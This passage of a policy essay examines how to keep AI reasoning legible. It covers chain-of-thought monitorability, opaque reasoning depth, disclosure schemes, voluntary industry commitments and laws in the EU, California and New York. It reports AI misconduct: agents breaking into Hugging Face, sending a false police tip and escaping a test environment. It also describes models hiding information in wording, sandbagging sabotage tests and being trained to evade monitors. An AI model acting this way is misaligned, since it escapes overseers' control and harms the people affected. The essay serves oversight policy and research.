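|---|---|---|
| Keep graders away from the reasoning | Prevents only additional damage | Removes one cause |
| Stop pressure on answers from spreading to the reasoning | Prevents only additional damage | Removes another cause |
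| Limit hidden depth | Slows the decline | Prevents the part due to architecture |
| Use a smaller model that reasons for longer | Works until small models also stop needing the text | Keeps working |
| Train the model to write informative reasoning | Might offset some of the decline | Might repair the damage |
| Publish measurements of monitorability | Shows when monitors stop being reliable | Shows which companies are doing damage |
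| Stop at a level of capability that monitors can handle | Works | Gives up more than necessary |

Publishing measurements is the easiest of these to defend because it helps whichever side of the dispute is right. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers give outsiders access to the reasoning and report four things: how natural the text is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the text improves their detection. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reported all four.

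OpenAI made part of this easier in April 2026, when it released most of its monitorability evaluation datasets and the code for calculating g-mean² (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). draganover wants every leading company to publish how its models' no-CoT capability changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. If different companies' models followed the same curve, that would be strong evidence that general capability is responsible. Large gaps between companies at the same perplexity would suggest that some had found a way to keep their models more dependent on text.

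If capability turns out to be the main cause of the fall in readability, the measure in the bottom row of the table is the only complete solution. It would require a company to hold back a better model because its monitors could no longer follow it, even though rivals could still release theirs.

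## The 2025 joint statement and voluntary commitments between companies

A company that accepts a worse or more expensive model to keep its reasoning readable loses less if its rivals do the same. An agreement to do this looked possible in July 2025, because the paper by Korbak and colleagues was also a joint statement by researchers at competing companies. Of its 41 authors, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI and five at Anthropic. They included Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Meta and Amazon had one author each. Nobody from Elon Musk's xAI or a Chinese developer took part.

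No company signed it, however. According to a note on the first page, the paper gives the views of the individual authors and "not necessarily of their affiliated institutions".

### What the authors asked developers to do

The 2025 joint statement recommended that developers "consider the impact of development decisions" on monitorability. It asked them to create tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. Developers could stop publishing the results if the tests turned out to have no safety value for them.

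The wording was weakest where developers had the most to lose by following the advice. If a new architecture made reasoning impossible to monitor, developers "might consider" whether to go ahead with it, and would explain their decision in the system card if they released the model. If monitorability fell during training, they "might prefer" an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the fall.

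OpenAI could release Astra without clearly going against anything in the joint statement. It had built the tests and published the bad results along with the good ones. It has not confirmed what architecture Astra uses, but it could reply that the statement's request about architectures covered only those whose reasoning nobody can monitor. Astra's control over its reasoning rose during reinforcement learning, so an earlier checkpoint might have been easier to monitor, but the statement left the choice of checkpoint to the developer. A rival in 2025 could not have predicted from the statement what OpenAI would do in 2026.

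Korbak and colleagues avoided firmer language for a reason they gave themselves. They warned that firm commitments to protect the chain of thought in its current form could get in the way of better safety methods, such as a kind of process supervision that improved how models behave. In a later talk, Korbak argued that most policies on monitorability involve complicated trade-offs, and that the only one without a significant downside was to measure it and use the measurements in decisions. This is a fair description of what researchers knew in mid-2025, but such a policy still allows a company to release a model with poor monitorability after considering the result.

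### The Frontier Model Forum's norms

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work on the safety of advanced AI. The Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), dated 27 January, recommends four norms for the industry.

| Norm | How the Forum qualified it |
|---|---|
| Develop and publish tests of monitorability | Developers report results "as appropriate", once standard tests exist |
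| Don't train the chain of thought to "look nice" | "All else equal" and "where appropriate" |
| Prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps | "All else equal", and only until interpretability gives similar insight |
| Treat monitorability as a key safety feature | Developers "might choose" to give up a slight gain in capability |

The third norm went further than the 2025 statement by specifying which kind of architecture developers should prefer. But the qualifier "all else equal" greatly weakens it. Developers adopt a new architecture because it is better or cheaper, so all else is never equal when they have to choose. The norm doesn't specify whether the training computation saved by looping would justify a small loss of monitorability, or even a large one.

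The Forum's example is an easy case, in which a company might reject a change to its algorithms that would make its model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. Astra was a harder case because it was a large advance in capability and its reasoning became only somewhat harder to read. Astra may also satisfy the third norm as written, because even a model that loops a few times has to write out long chains of reasoning.

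The Frontier Model Forum added that other considerations might override several of its recommendations, and again gave process supervision as an example. Still, the brief established that the leading companies' own organisation regarded hidden reasoning as a significant disadvantage of an architecture. An employee could cite that in an internal argument, but the brief did not specify what the employee's managers had to give up.

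### What companies promised on their own

In the Astra system card, OpenAI promised to accept no further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new evidence of alignment. This promise was stronger in one respect, because it named something the company would refuse to do. But OpenAI has not said what it would measure, what score would count as the limit, or who would decide whether the new evidence was good enough. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4's depth is more specific, but it describes the models of September 2026 and is not a promise about later ones.

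Other promises concerned access for outsiders. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called this a great idea and promised to do the same. Evaluators with that much access could check many claims about monitorability, but the promise doesn't set a standard to check them against.

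Anthropic has also written that it would "generally seek" to share information about architecture with evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warned that this information could easily leak. Google DeepMind says it may let outsiders read raw reasoning if that is proportionate to a particular purpose. In both cases, the company decides whether to share.

In *The case for reasoning transparency*, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan call for developers to commit to transparent architectures, possibly with regulation as well. Both work at Google DeepMind and signed the 2025 statement, but they ask for more than the company has promised. Their essay was written for the DeepMind Institute, a website where Google DeepMind publishes essays on advanced AI. Under their proposal, before moving away from written reasoning, a developer would have to show that the new model would be no harder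 to monitor. The 2025 statement put no such burden of proof on developers, who only had to think about the problem.

### What the companies disclose

Companies that won't promise a result might at least report enough for others to see what is happening. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, by Jacob Davies and Theo Bearman, describes what those reports should contain. Davies published an early version with Oliver Guest in July 2026, and the November update takes account of Astra.

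Davies and Bearman argue that monitoring works only if five conditions hold. The model must write out its reasoning and need to do so for complex tasks, people must be able to read the text, and the text must match the model's computation. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and it must do this better with the reasoning than from actions alone.

For the July version, Davies and Guest listed 21 things a developer could disclose and scored each from 1 to 5 on five questions: how informative it is, whether there is a good way to measure it, whether outsiders could verify it, how easily a developer could collect it, and how likely companies would be to agree to it. For each condition, Davies and Bearman generally recommend the disclosure with the highest total score. Two disclosures about readability tied at 18 out of 25, so they recommend the more direct one, a rating of how easily a person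 can follow the text, over a measure of how much the model writes.

| Condition | Disclosure they chose | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs written reasoning | Access to raw reasoning and details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders | Partial |
| People can read it | Average rating from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow) | Partial |
| It matches the computation | Scores on a group of faithfulness tests | Partial |
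| The monitor catches harm | Share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses | Partial |
| Reading it helps | Monitor's results with reasoning only, actions only, and both | Full |

The faithfulness disclosure needs several tests because reasoning can mislead in different ways. A model may settle on an answer first and invent reasons afterwards, which planted hints can reveal. It may need to write text to compute, even though the words have little to do with the computation. Researchers can look for this by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes as expected. The model may also hide information in its choice of words. If it does worse when researchers reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, the original wording contained information that a reader would miss.

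All three companies received the same marks, so the audit cannot show which is most open. "Partial" covers cases as different as results in a single subject and results that appear only in a research paper. Google DeepMind already reports readability in the form that Davies and Bearman want but does not systematically report faithfulness in its safety reports. OpenAI and Anthropic both report faithfulness, but they use different tests. Davies and Bearman conclude that the full set is feasible because at least one developer has reported each item. Their table strongly supports this only for the last item, since no company got full marks on the other four.

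The marks also measure how much a company discloses rather than how readable its models are, so a company could get full marks while reporting that its models had become impossible to monitor. Still, voluntary reporting has already revealed a trend toward models that are harder to monitor. Besides OpenAI's report on Astra, Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Google DeepMind described monitoring Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging compared to past models", though it still found the reasoning legible and informative.

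Davies and Bearman expected publicity to make companies more careful, and expected shared reporting to reassure each company that its rivals were also making sacrifices to preserve monitorability. Astra is the best test so far of whether publicity works. Its system card drew heavy criticism, and US Senator Chris Van Hollen pressed Altman about the model. But OpenAI had released Astra knowing what the system card contained, and Davies and Bearman acknowledge that reputation alone may not be enough. Whether shared reporting would reassure companies remains untested, because they measure different things in different ways and outsiders can't rerun most of the tests.

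### Redwood's proposal for verified reports

On 10 September 2026, nine days after the news report about Astra's architecture, Redwood Research published a plan for disclosures that outsiders could check. Its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* asks companies to report their models' opaque serial depth, Google DeepMind's measure of hidden computation.

The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes that only the company uses. A company loses less by abandoning a prototype than by abandoning a finished product. Outsiders would also learn about a new architecture before rivals had a reason to copy it.

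Companies would report each depth as a multiple of the depth of a publicly downloadable model, calculated in the same way. If the downloadable model has a depth of 60 layers and a company reports 1.7 times that, anyone can work out that the company's model is about 102 layers deep. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with Pachocki's comparison, because GPT-4's depth is secret.

An outside evaluator would verify the figures but might not need to see the design. Redwood Research suggests the evaluator could interview employees and give them a way to report false claims. This protects trade secrets better than handing over documents, but it works only if employees know enough to notice a false figure and are willing to report it.

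Depth doesn't capture everything that matters, as Astra showed. Redwood Research therefore also suggests comparing how much a new method improves a model's ability without written reasoning to how much it improves the model overall. Suppose the score without written reasoning has in the past risen 5 points for every 10 points of overall progress. If a new method raises the overall score by 10 points and the score without written reasoning by 15, it has increased hidden reasoning three times as much as usual. This comparison would reveal a problem whatever its cause, including changes in training data that don't affect depth.

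Companies would also test whether they can make a model do a harmful side task without revealing it in its reasoning. They would start with a simple instruction, then search for better instructions, and then train the model to evade the monitor. The training matters because a model might deliberately do badly on the test. Outside experts would see the full results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, perhaps every six months.

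Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that allow more hidden reasoning. The policy would explain which designs the company considers risky, what evidence would show that one is safe, and how the company weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood Research also wants companies to reveal roughly how much of their research goes into such designs. It does not propose a maximum depth, so a company could comply while openly giving up readable reasoning. This makes the plan easier to accept than a limit. The plan would mainly replace rumours with figures that a later agreement could use.

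### Calls for a shared commitment

After the reports about Astra, several people who had signed the 2025 statement asked for something firmer. Jasmine Wang, who had been at the UK AI Security Institute when the statement came out, called for a commitment or standard across several companies to avoid neuralese. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, wanted the leading companies to commit never to train a recurrent or otherwise unmonitorable frontier model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to create an industry-wide standard, which he said would take careful technical specifications as well as political will.

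By early December 2026 no group of companies had announced such a commitment. The closest thing is an accord that the White House published on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. This time the companies themselves made the promise, including xAI. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and internal controls.

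The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

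None of these five commitments mentions readable reasoning or architecture. A company could include monitorability in its minimum standards, and an auditor could then check it, but each company writes its own standards. The accord does show that rivals can agree on deadlines within about two months when the government brings them together.

Employees have continued to go further than their companies. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports on a July statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development. Its signatories included senior executives. As in 2025, the statement expressed a widely shared worry but could not bind the companies they worked for.

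### A term that outsiders can check

A shared commitment needs a rule that two companies would apply the same way. "No neuralese" is clear for a system like Coconut but unclear for a looped model, which still writes text. If "neuralese" meant all unreadable computation, as roon uses the word, every company would break the rule immediately.

A limit on depth is much easier to define, but one as loose as Pachocki's would not have prevented Astra's decline. A minimum monitorability score would be closer to what people care about, but a company could learn to do well on a fixed test without making its reasoning more informative. An average score can also hide a loss of monitorability in a narrow area.

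Davies and Bearman avoided prescribing particular tests, partly to make their disclosures harder to game and partly because outside researchers wanted developers to have flexibility. That flexibility suits a reporting scheme but would weaken a pledge, because each company could choose the test its own model did best on. An outside body could solve much of this by choosing the tests and changing some of them each year, but none yet does so for monitorability.

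The most workable pledge would probably combine a depth limit, a ban on replacing written reasoning, and a requirement to explain any large fall in scores on shared tests. An evaluator can check the first two from a model's design. The third would catch a case like Astra without setting a fixed threshold, since no one knows exactly which score is safe.

### Secrecy

Companies have commercial reasons to hide their models' designs and reasoning text. A rival could copy a more efficient architecture or train its own model on the raw reasoning. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI also gave a safety reason for secrecy. He argued that publishing technical methods helps powerful AI spread faster, so anyone who discloses them should have an exceptionally good reason.

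Secrecy makes it hard for a company to prove that it is keeping an agreement. After the news report in September, rivals had to judge OpenAI's architecture from a leak and a short statement by Pachocki. Some early reactions assumed that most of Astra's reasoning was unreadable. Pachocki replied publicly because such a false belief could start a race in which other companies gave up readable reasoning to match something OpenAI had not done.

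Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who could settle such a dispute by confirming a single figure, such as a model's depth relative to a public model, and keeping the rest of the design confidential. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to refuse all checks, though it can justify limiting who does them.

### Competition law

American competition law forbids rivals from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If several companies agreed not to use looping, they would jointly give up a technique that makes models cheaper to train. They could argue that this protects the public, but US courts have been wary of that defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. A narrow technical standard would probably be easier to defend than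 a ban on bidding, but the companies could not be sure of winning.

The legal risk depends on what companies agree to. Sharing test methods and publishing results is much safer than jointly refusing to use a technique, because each company remains free to build whatever it likes. A company can also make a promise on its own, but it can't easily make that promise depend on a private understanding with its rivals. Without such an understanding, it may be the only company to accept the disadvantage.

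Amodei wants the US government to help companies coordinate on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Altman welcomed federal standards but, according to ABC News, said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Altman is right about steps that one company can take alone. OpenAI could define its own "limit" now without consulting anyone, so competition law does not explain why it has left the limit undefined.

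### What a firmer pledge could have changed

The clearest benefit of a voluntary commitment would have been fewer accidents in training. When Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Thinking, graders saw some of the reasoning they were supposed to ignore. All three models came out in 2026, after the joint statement. If the companies had promised in July 2025 to keep graders away from the reasoning and to have someone check, they would probably have found these errors sooner. Checking takes so little staff time that no company would have fallen behind by agreeing to it.

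A pledge could also have produced comparable measurements. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had run the same tests from late 2025, researchers would have had most of a year of results by the time Astra appeared. They could have compared how readability fell as each company's models improved, which might have shown how much of the decline a developer can avoid.

A pledge would have done less about Astra itself. The companies are unlikely to have accepted a depth limit much stricter than the one OpenAI says it already meets, and Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers attribute most of the decline to causes other than depth. A pledge might have required OpenAI to explain the decline before releasing the model, and perhaps to delay the release. But OpenAI is very unlikely to have agreed beforehand to cancel such a large advance over a problem that its full monitoring system still mostly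 caught.

July 2025 was also early for precise promises. OpenAI published its main set of monitorability tests that December, and Google DeepMind published its measure of opaque serial depth in March 2026. In April OpenAI released most of its test data. The best opportunity came in the spring of 2026, when companies had a norm from the Frontier Model Forum and the tools to make it specific, and several months remained before Astra. They could have replaced "all else equal" with a number and agreed to review it every year, to address the worry that firm commitments would outlive their usefulness. Companies acting alone had to guess how far the others would go, but an agreement on grading, measurement and a generous limit on depth was realistic with a government willing to convene them, as one was that September.

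## Laws and proposed rules on how models are trained

A government can impose a rule on companies that would never agree to one voluntarily, and companies that obey it don't have to defend it as a private agreement with their competitors. By late 2026 the EU, California and New York had adopted laws on the most advanced AI models. These laws mostly require developers to describe what they have built and how they manage its risks. None bans latent reasoning or training against the chain of thought, or limits how much of a model's reasoning can go unwritten.

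### What developers have to tell the EU

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any such model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, gives these developers one way to meet their duties. Signing is optional, but a developer that refuses still has to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

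The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk. Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Four provisions are directly relevant to readable reasoning.

| Measure | What the developer provides | When |
|---|---|---|
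| 7.1 | An outline of the architecture and training method, and how they differ from those of its earlier models | In the Model Report |
| 7.5 | Information on major changes in risk, for example a chain of thought that is "less legible by humans", or a new architecture that greatly improves efficiency | In the Model Report |
| 3.5 | Free access for independent evaluators to the model and to its chain of thought, if it has one | After release |
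| 10.1 | A detailed description of the architecture | When the AI Office asks |

A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 working days late, but it must send an interim version without delay that includes the information under Measure 7.5. The AI Office should therefore hear about a serious loss of legibility at about the time the model comes out.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that the Code turns the main request of the 2025 joint statement into a filing with a named recipient. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026. OpenAI released Astra a month later, so while rivals argued about its architecture from a leak and a short statement, the AI Office could have asked OpenAI for the design. It would have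 had to keep the answer confidential, so asking would not have reassured the rivals.

The AI Office may not have enough specialists to use what it receives. When the experts who chaired the drafting finished their work, they urged the Commission to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that no one there was responsible for following developments in frontier AI and working out what they meant for the Office.

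The Code comes closest to a limit in Measure 4.2, which lets a developer proceed only if it judges the model's risks acceptable. If a developer's safety argument depends on monitors that read the chain of thought, a fall in legibility weakens that argument, and the developer has to reassess the risk. However, each developer writes its own criteria and can base its argument on something else, in which case it has less to explain if the model's reasoning becomes unreadable.

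### California and New York

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A less strict successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch".

The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The framework must cover risks from models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Developers must also report certain serious incidents to the state, such as a model deceiving its developer outside a test to defeat monitoring.

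These duties give companies some reason to monitor their models, but SB 53 sets no standard for how well the monitoring must work. A company could comply by accurately describing a weak monitor and then using it as described. The duty to report incidents may slightly favour opaque models, since a company that can't read its model's reasoning will notice fewer deceptions to report.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Before finalizing it, lawmakers replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The codified version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), includes a section on rulemaking. If that rulemaking power extends to the content of developers' disclosures, New York could ask for monitorability scores without passing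 another law.

Neither state tells developers what evidence to keep after an incident. LaRoche (2026) identified this gap in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, two months after the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators of that break-in had relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. A duty to store the raw reasoning of internal agents for a year or two would be a modest addition to either law. It would preserve the text that models still write, though it wouldn't stop anyone from building a less readable model.

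Senator Chris Van Hollen questioned OpenAI about Astra, but a single senator can't compel a company to answer or to open its models for inspection. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy at the White House in 2025, has argued for mandatory independent technical audits. An auditor with legal access could see much that OpenAI would not tell Redwood, such as how much training the accidental grading had affected. But without a legal standard for monitorability, the auditor could only check whether the company had told the truth about how monitorable its models were.

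### When a rule is worth its cost

The most direct study of what governments could do is *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Delaney, Guest and Araujo wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They worried mainly that competition would push companies towards new architectures that reason without text.

Their choice of remedy depends on how large the monitorability tax is relative to what society gains from readable reasoning. If the tax is small, companies could coordinate among themselves. If it is larger, a state or national government could require monitorable reasoning in all sufficiently advanced models, or refuse to buy models without it. If a national rule would drive research abroad or leave a country's own industry behind, governments would need an international agreement. They think one between the United States and China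 would be difficult but possible, if both came to see monitoring as important to their own safety.

Purchasing rules deserve more attention. A government can require readable reasoning in the AI it buys without having to define which architectures are illegal, and a developer that dislikes the terms can decline the contract. Such a rule would also give companies a customer that needs to inspect how a conclusion was reached, like the customers Elicit found in the drug industry. But a developer could comply by offering a separate, more readable model for government work and keeping its best model as opaque as before.

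When Delaney and his two co-authors were writing, nobody knew how much efficiency developers would lose by keeping AI reasoning readable. They asked a miscellaneous group of technical AI safety people how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time AGI arrived. The median answer was ten times, but the answers varied enormously. One of the three authors guessed that coordination to keep reasoning readable would probably fail if latent reasoning was more than about three times as efficient.

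By that standard, companies could easily bear a rule against looping, since *SMELT* found that looping saves less than a fifth of training computation. We don't yet know how much of a disadvantage it would be for frontier models to avoid full latent reasoning. In the small models that Ferreira and colleagues tested, latent reasoning was less accurate than written reasoning at mathematics, so avoiding it was no disadvantage at that scale.

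The same author also worried that a rule might hold for a few years and then collapse. Companies would by then have much more computing power and could apply all of it at once to architectures the rule had barred, which might cause a sudden jump in the abilities of models that nobody could read. This is a good argument for letting researchers study such architectures at small scale while the rule is in force. Delaney and colleagues recommended that outside researchers work on monitoring these architectures in any case. They also recommended that developers publish monitorability results and that governments prepare ways to verify compliance, since both would be useful whatever the tax turns out to be.

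### Accountability and liability

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that advances in capability must not make AI less scrutable, because AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability. They wrote in November, after a run of incidents that went well beyond the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's agents had sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini had broken out of an outside company's test environment and hacked several businesses.

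Lawmakers have a reason to protect readable reasoning even if monitors rarely prevent harm, because after an accident a court needs to know what happened and whether the developer should have expected it. A record of actions can show that an agent sent the police a false tip, but often not whether the agent was trying to mislead them or had misunderstood its instructions. The two cases require different fixes, and different people may be responsible.

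Legislators could require AI agents to be readable. Courts could also make opacity more expensive through negligence law. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article in the Journal of Tort Law, proposes a way to do this. An injured person who sues for negligence generally has to show that the harm was foreseeable. A developer might answer that nobody could have foreseen the strange chain of events inside its model. The article argues that this answer misplaces responsibility, because developers often choose accuracy and efficiency over interpretability. It recommends relaxing the foreseeability requirement for people injured by autonomous agents.

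Under this approach, a company could adopt latent reasoning but would find it harder to escape liability by arguing that its model was unpredictable. No inspector would have to decide which architectures count as opaque. But the proposal covers only personal injury, and courts would apply it only after someone had been hurt. Plaintiffs in ordinary litigation can also use a model's written reasoning as evidence against its developer, so a company worried mainly about lawsuits might prefer a model that writes less, unless courts held missing reasoning against the company.

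### Banning a method

A major advantage of banning latent reasoning is that an inspector could check compliance before training starts. The inspector would read the code that runs the model and look for anything that feeds internal numbers into the next step in place of a written token, as Coconut does.

A ban would need careful wording because ordinary language models already reuse internal states from earlier tokens, so a ban on carrying hidden information forward would prohibit them too. A narrower ban on feeding internal states from the top of the network back into the bottom between tokens would miss looped models, which do their extra computation before each token. A developer could also keep the tokens but make them meaningless to readers. A model that calculates with strings of dots, as in the 2024 experiment that Merrill worked on, reasons through text that people can't interpret.

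Such a ban would block useful work if it applied to every model. Ferreira and colleagues could not have tested probes on latent reasoning without training models that reason that way. Applying the ban only above a high threshold of training computation would still allow small experiments like theirs.

To enforce a ban on training against the chain of thought, an inspector would examine the reward code. Redwood's proposed automatic test would detect direct grading of the reasoning, but not cases where grading the answers also changes the reasoning. A developer could also shape the reasoning without any reward, by deleting transcripts with embarrassing reasoning and training the next model on the rest.

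This ban would harm research more than a ban on latent reasoning would, because it would forbid rewards designed to make reasoning more readable, as OpenAI's rule does if taken literally. If the law exempted such rewards, an inspector would have to judge the purpose and effect of each reward.

Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat accidents. If the law had fined OpenAI for every affected model it found, the company would have had a financial incentive not to look. A rule that waived penalties for errors a company promptly found and disclosed, but punished failure to check, would avoid that incentive.

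### Capping hidden depth

A limit on opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation between readable points, avoids arguments over what counts as "neuralese". It treats a looped model the same as an equally deep ordinary one, which is right if the concern is hidden computation. An inspector needs to know the architecture and the maximum number of loops the model can run, not just the number the company currently uses.

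The calculation still depends on a judgement about what people can read. Under a cap of twice the ordinary depth, DiffusionGemma would be legal if the inspector counted its intermediate drafts as readable. If not, it could be far over the limit. Developers would therefore have an incentive to produce intermediate text that looks readable enough to count.

The number is also hard to choose. A cap low enough to satisfy Irving's objection might rule out ordinary frontier models. A generous cap would mainly prevent extreme designs, and it would have permitted Astra if Pachocki's figure is accurate. The cap would also block research on very deep or looped models that might prove easy to monitor, though a threshold could again exempt small models.

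### Requiring a monitor that works

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has suggested that companies agree to use a model internally only if it fails, in testing, to complete sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it. The test would resemble SHADE-Arena, with a difficult hidden task and a monitor about as capable as the model. Testers would try hard to get the model to succeed, since the test is meant to show whether it could fool the monitor, not whether it would normally try to.

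The monitor could use any interpretability tools that the company uses in practice. A company that adopted latent reasoning could therefore pass if it had learned to read internal states well enough. A company that failed could improve its monitor or undo whatever had made the model harder to read. Hubinger hoped that both sides of the disagreement about the value of readable reasoning could accept the test, because each side expects it to prove them right. He suggested starting with a joint statement, a transparency requirement or a call for legislation.

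An inspector would check the test results, the monitor, and how hard the testers had tried to make the model succeed. Hubinger considered the last check the trickiest. Training a model directly against the monitor would probably be too harsh a test in the long run, while only asking it to evade the monitor could be too easy. The outcome would also depend on the maximum success rate allowed. Claude Mythos Preview, with a 3.8% success rate on SHADE-Arena, would fail if the limit were 1% but pass if it were 5%.

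A critic replied that this dispute would come at the worst possible moment, because by the time anyone can run the test, the company has paid for the model and many employees want to release it. Every doubt about the method would then become an argument for releasing the model. Undoing a new architecture means repeating the training run, so the company would more likely apply light extra training, declare the problem fixed and test again. The critic preferred to add a rule about architecture, which a company can follow before it pays for training.

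Hubinger's side of the exchange was that people find it easier to stop a new design once they have clear evidence that it is harmful. But that evidence may come too late, because a new architecture might change how fast hidden reasoning improves without changing the starting point much. Suppose that the longest task a model can do without writing grows by half in each generation under the old design and doubles under the new one:

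| Generation | Old design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Second | 15 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Third | 22.5 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Fourth | about 34 minutes | 80 minutes |

These invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. The first comparison is uninformative, and the difference in the second could be due to better data. The difference is obvious by the fourth generation, but by then the company has built its software and perhaps its chips around the new design.

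The sabotage test also covers only behaviour its designers thought of, whereas people reading a chain of thought sometimes find problems nobody was looking for. A model could pass by deliberately doing badly, and OpenAI thought it probably could not reliably detect this in Astra. Still, of these rules, this one would block the least research, because it restricts how a model is used and not the experiments that lead to it. It is also the only one that would respond if a model became harder to monitor only because it was smarter. In that case it would cap capability, which makes it more protective but much harder for a company to accept.

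A law could combine the strengths of these approaches by banning large models that replace written reasoning with internal states and requiring an outside body to run and publish a sabotage test before a company relies on any new frontier model. An inspector can check early whether a model breaks the ban. I would let a regulator set the test's pass mark and revise it as needed. The EU Code proposes regular reviews about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, but even that is slow for an industry that releases new models every few months.

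### Open models, China and internal use

Anyone can inspect the architecture of a model whose weights are public, calculate its depth and read its raw reasoning, so a rule about architecture would be easier to verify for these models than for closed ones. Controlling what happens after release is much harder, because users can retrain the model to hide its reasoning or not write any. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found that such retraining removes the controls built into a model, although a cloud company that hosts the model can still apply its own.

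The EU can apply its rules to a Chinese company that offers a model in Europe, but it can't easily inspect a company that serves only customers in China. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. These limits matter especially for a ban on looping, because researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University produced some of the best evidence that looping works. If the United States and Europe banned looping, they would give up a modest saving that Chinese developers already know how to obtain.

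The most important gap in these rules may be companies' internal use of models. A signatory to the EU Code has to manage risk throughout development, but its Model Report is due only when it puts the model on the market. A company could therefore use an unreadable model to write code and run experiments for months before the EU received any report about it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working inside OpenAI. SB 53's framework covers internal use, but only in terms that the company chooses. Hubinger's proposal addresses this gap best because its test comes before internal use.

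Thresholds based on training computation can also leave capable models outside these laws. Ansari describes how a developer can train a smaller model and make up the difference by having it reason for longer or make many attempts. An ability that would need 10^26 calculations of training in one design might need only 10^24 in another, far below any of the laws' thresholds. The extra reasoning might give people more to read if it is in text, but if it is latent, the least readable models could be the ones that go uninspected.

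### What could have passed before 2026

A binding limit on training methods had almost no chance of becoming law before 2026. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in the same month that OpenAI announced o1, before most people had reason to think about protecting a chain of thought. OpenAI published its evidence about penalizing "bad thoughts" in March 2025, and the joint statement followed in July. Legislators who wanted to cap hidden depth would have had no accepted way to measure it until March 2026. Even the joint statement warned against firm commitments.

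A state ban on a technique that made models cheaper would also have faced political obstacles. California could pass SB 53 because it was much narrower than the bill that failed. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order intended to take control of AI regulation away from the states, about a week before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). Such a ban would have been an obvious target of that effort.

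The EU finished its Code in July 2025 but could not enforce the underlying duties for another year. With a similar delay, any limit adopted in late 2025 would probably have become enforceable only after companies had settled the designs of their 2026 models.

A duty to report was much more realistic, since the EU had already written one. California's legislators were still working on SB 53 when the Code and the joint statement came out. They could have required developers to publish how monitorable each new model was compared with its predecessor, and to keep the reasoning of internal agents for investigators. Companies would have had little to object to beyond the paperwork, and the law would have been in force eight months before Astra. Every large developer, including those that had never done so voluntarily, would have had to measure the same decline in monitorability and publish the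 result, though this would not have made Astra easier to read.

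## What a developer could afford to lose in a competitive market

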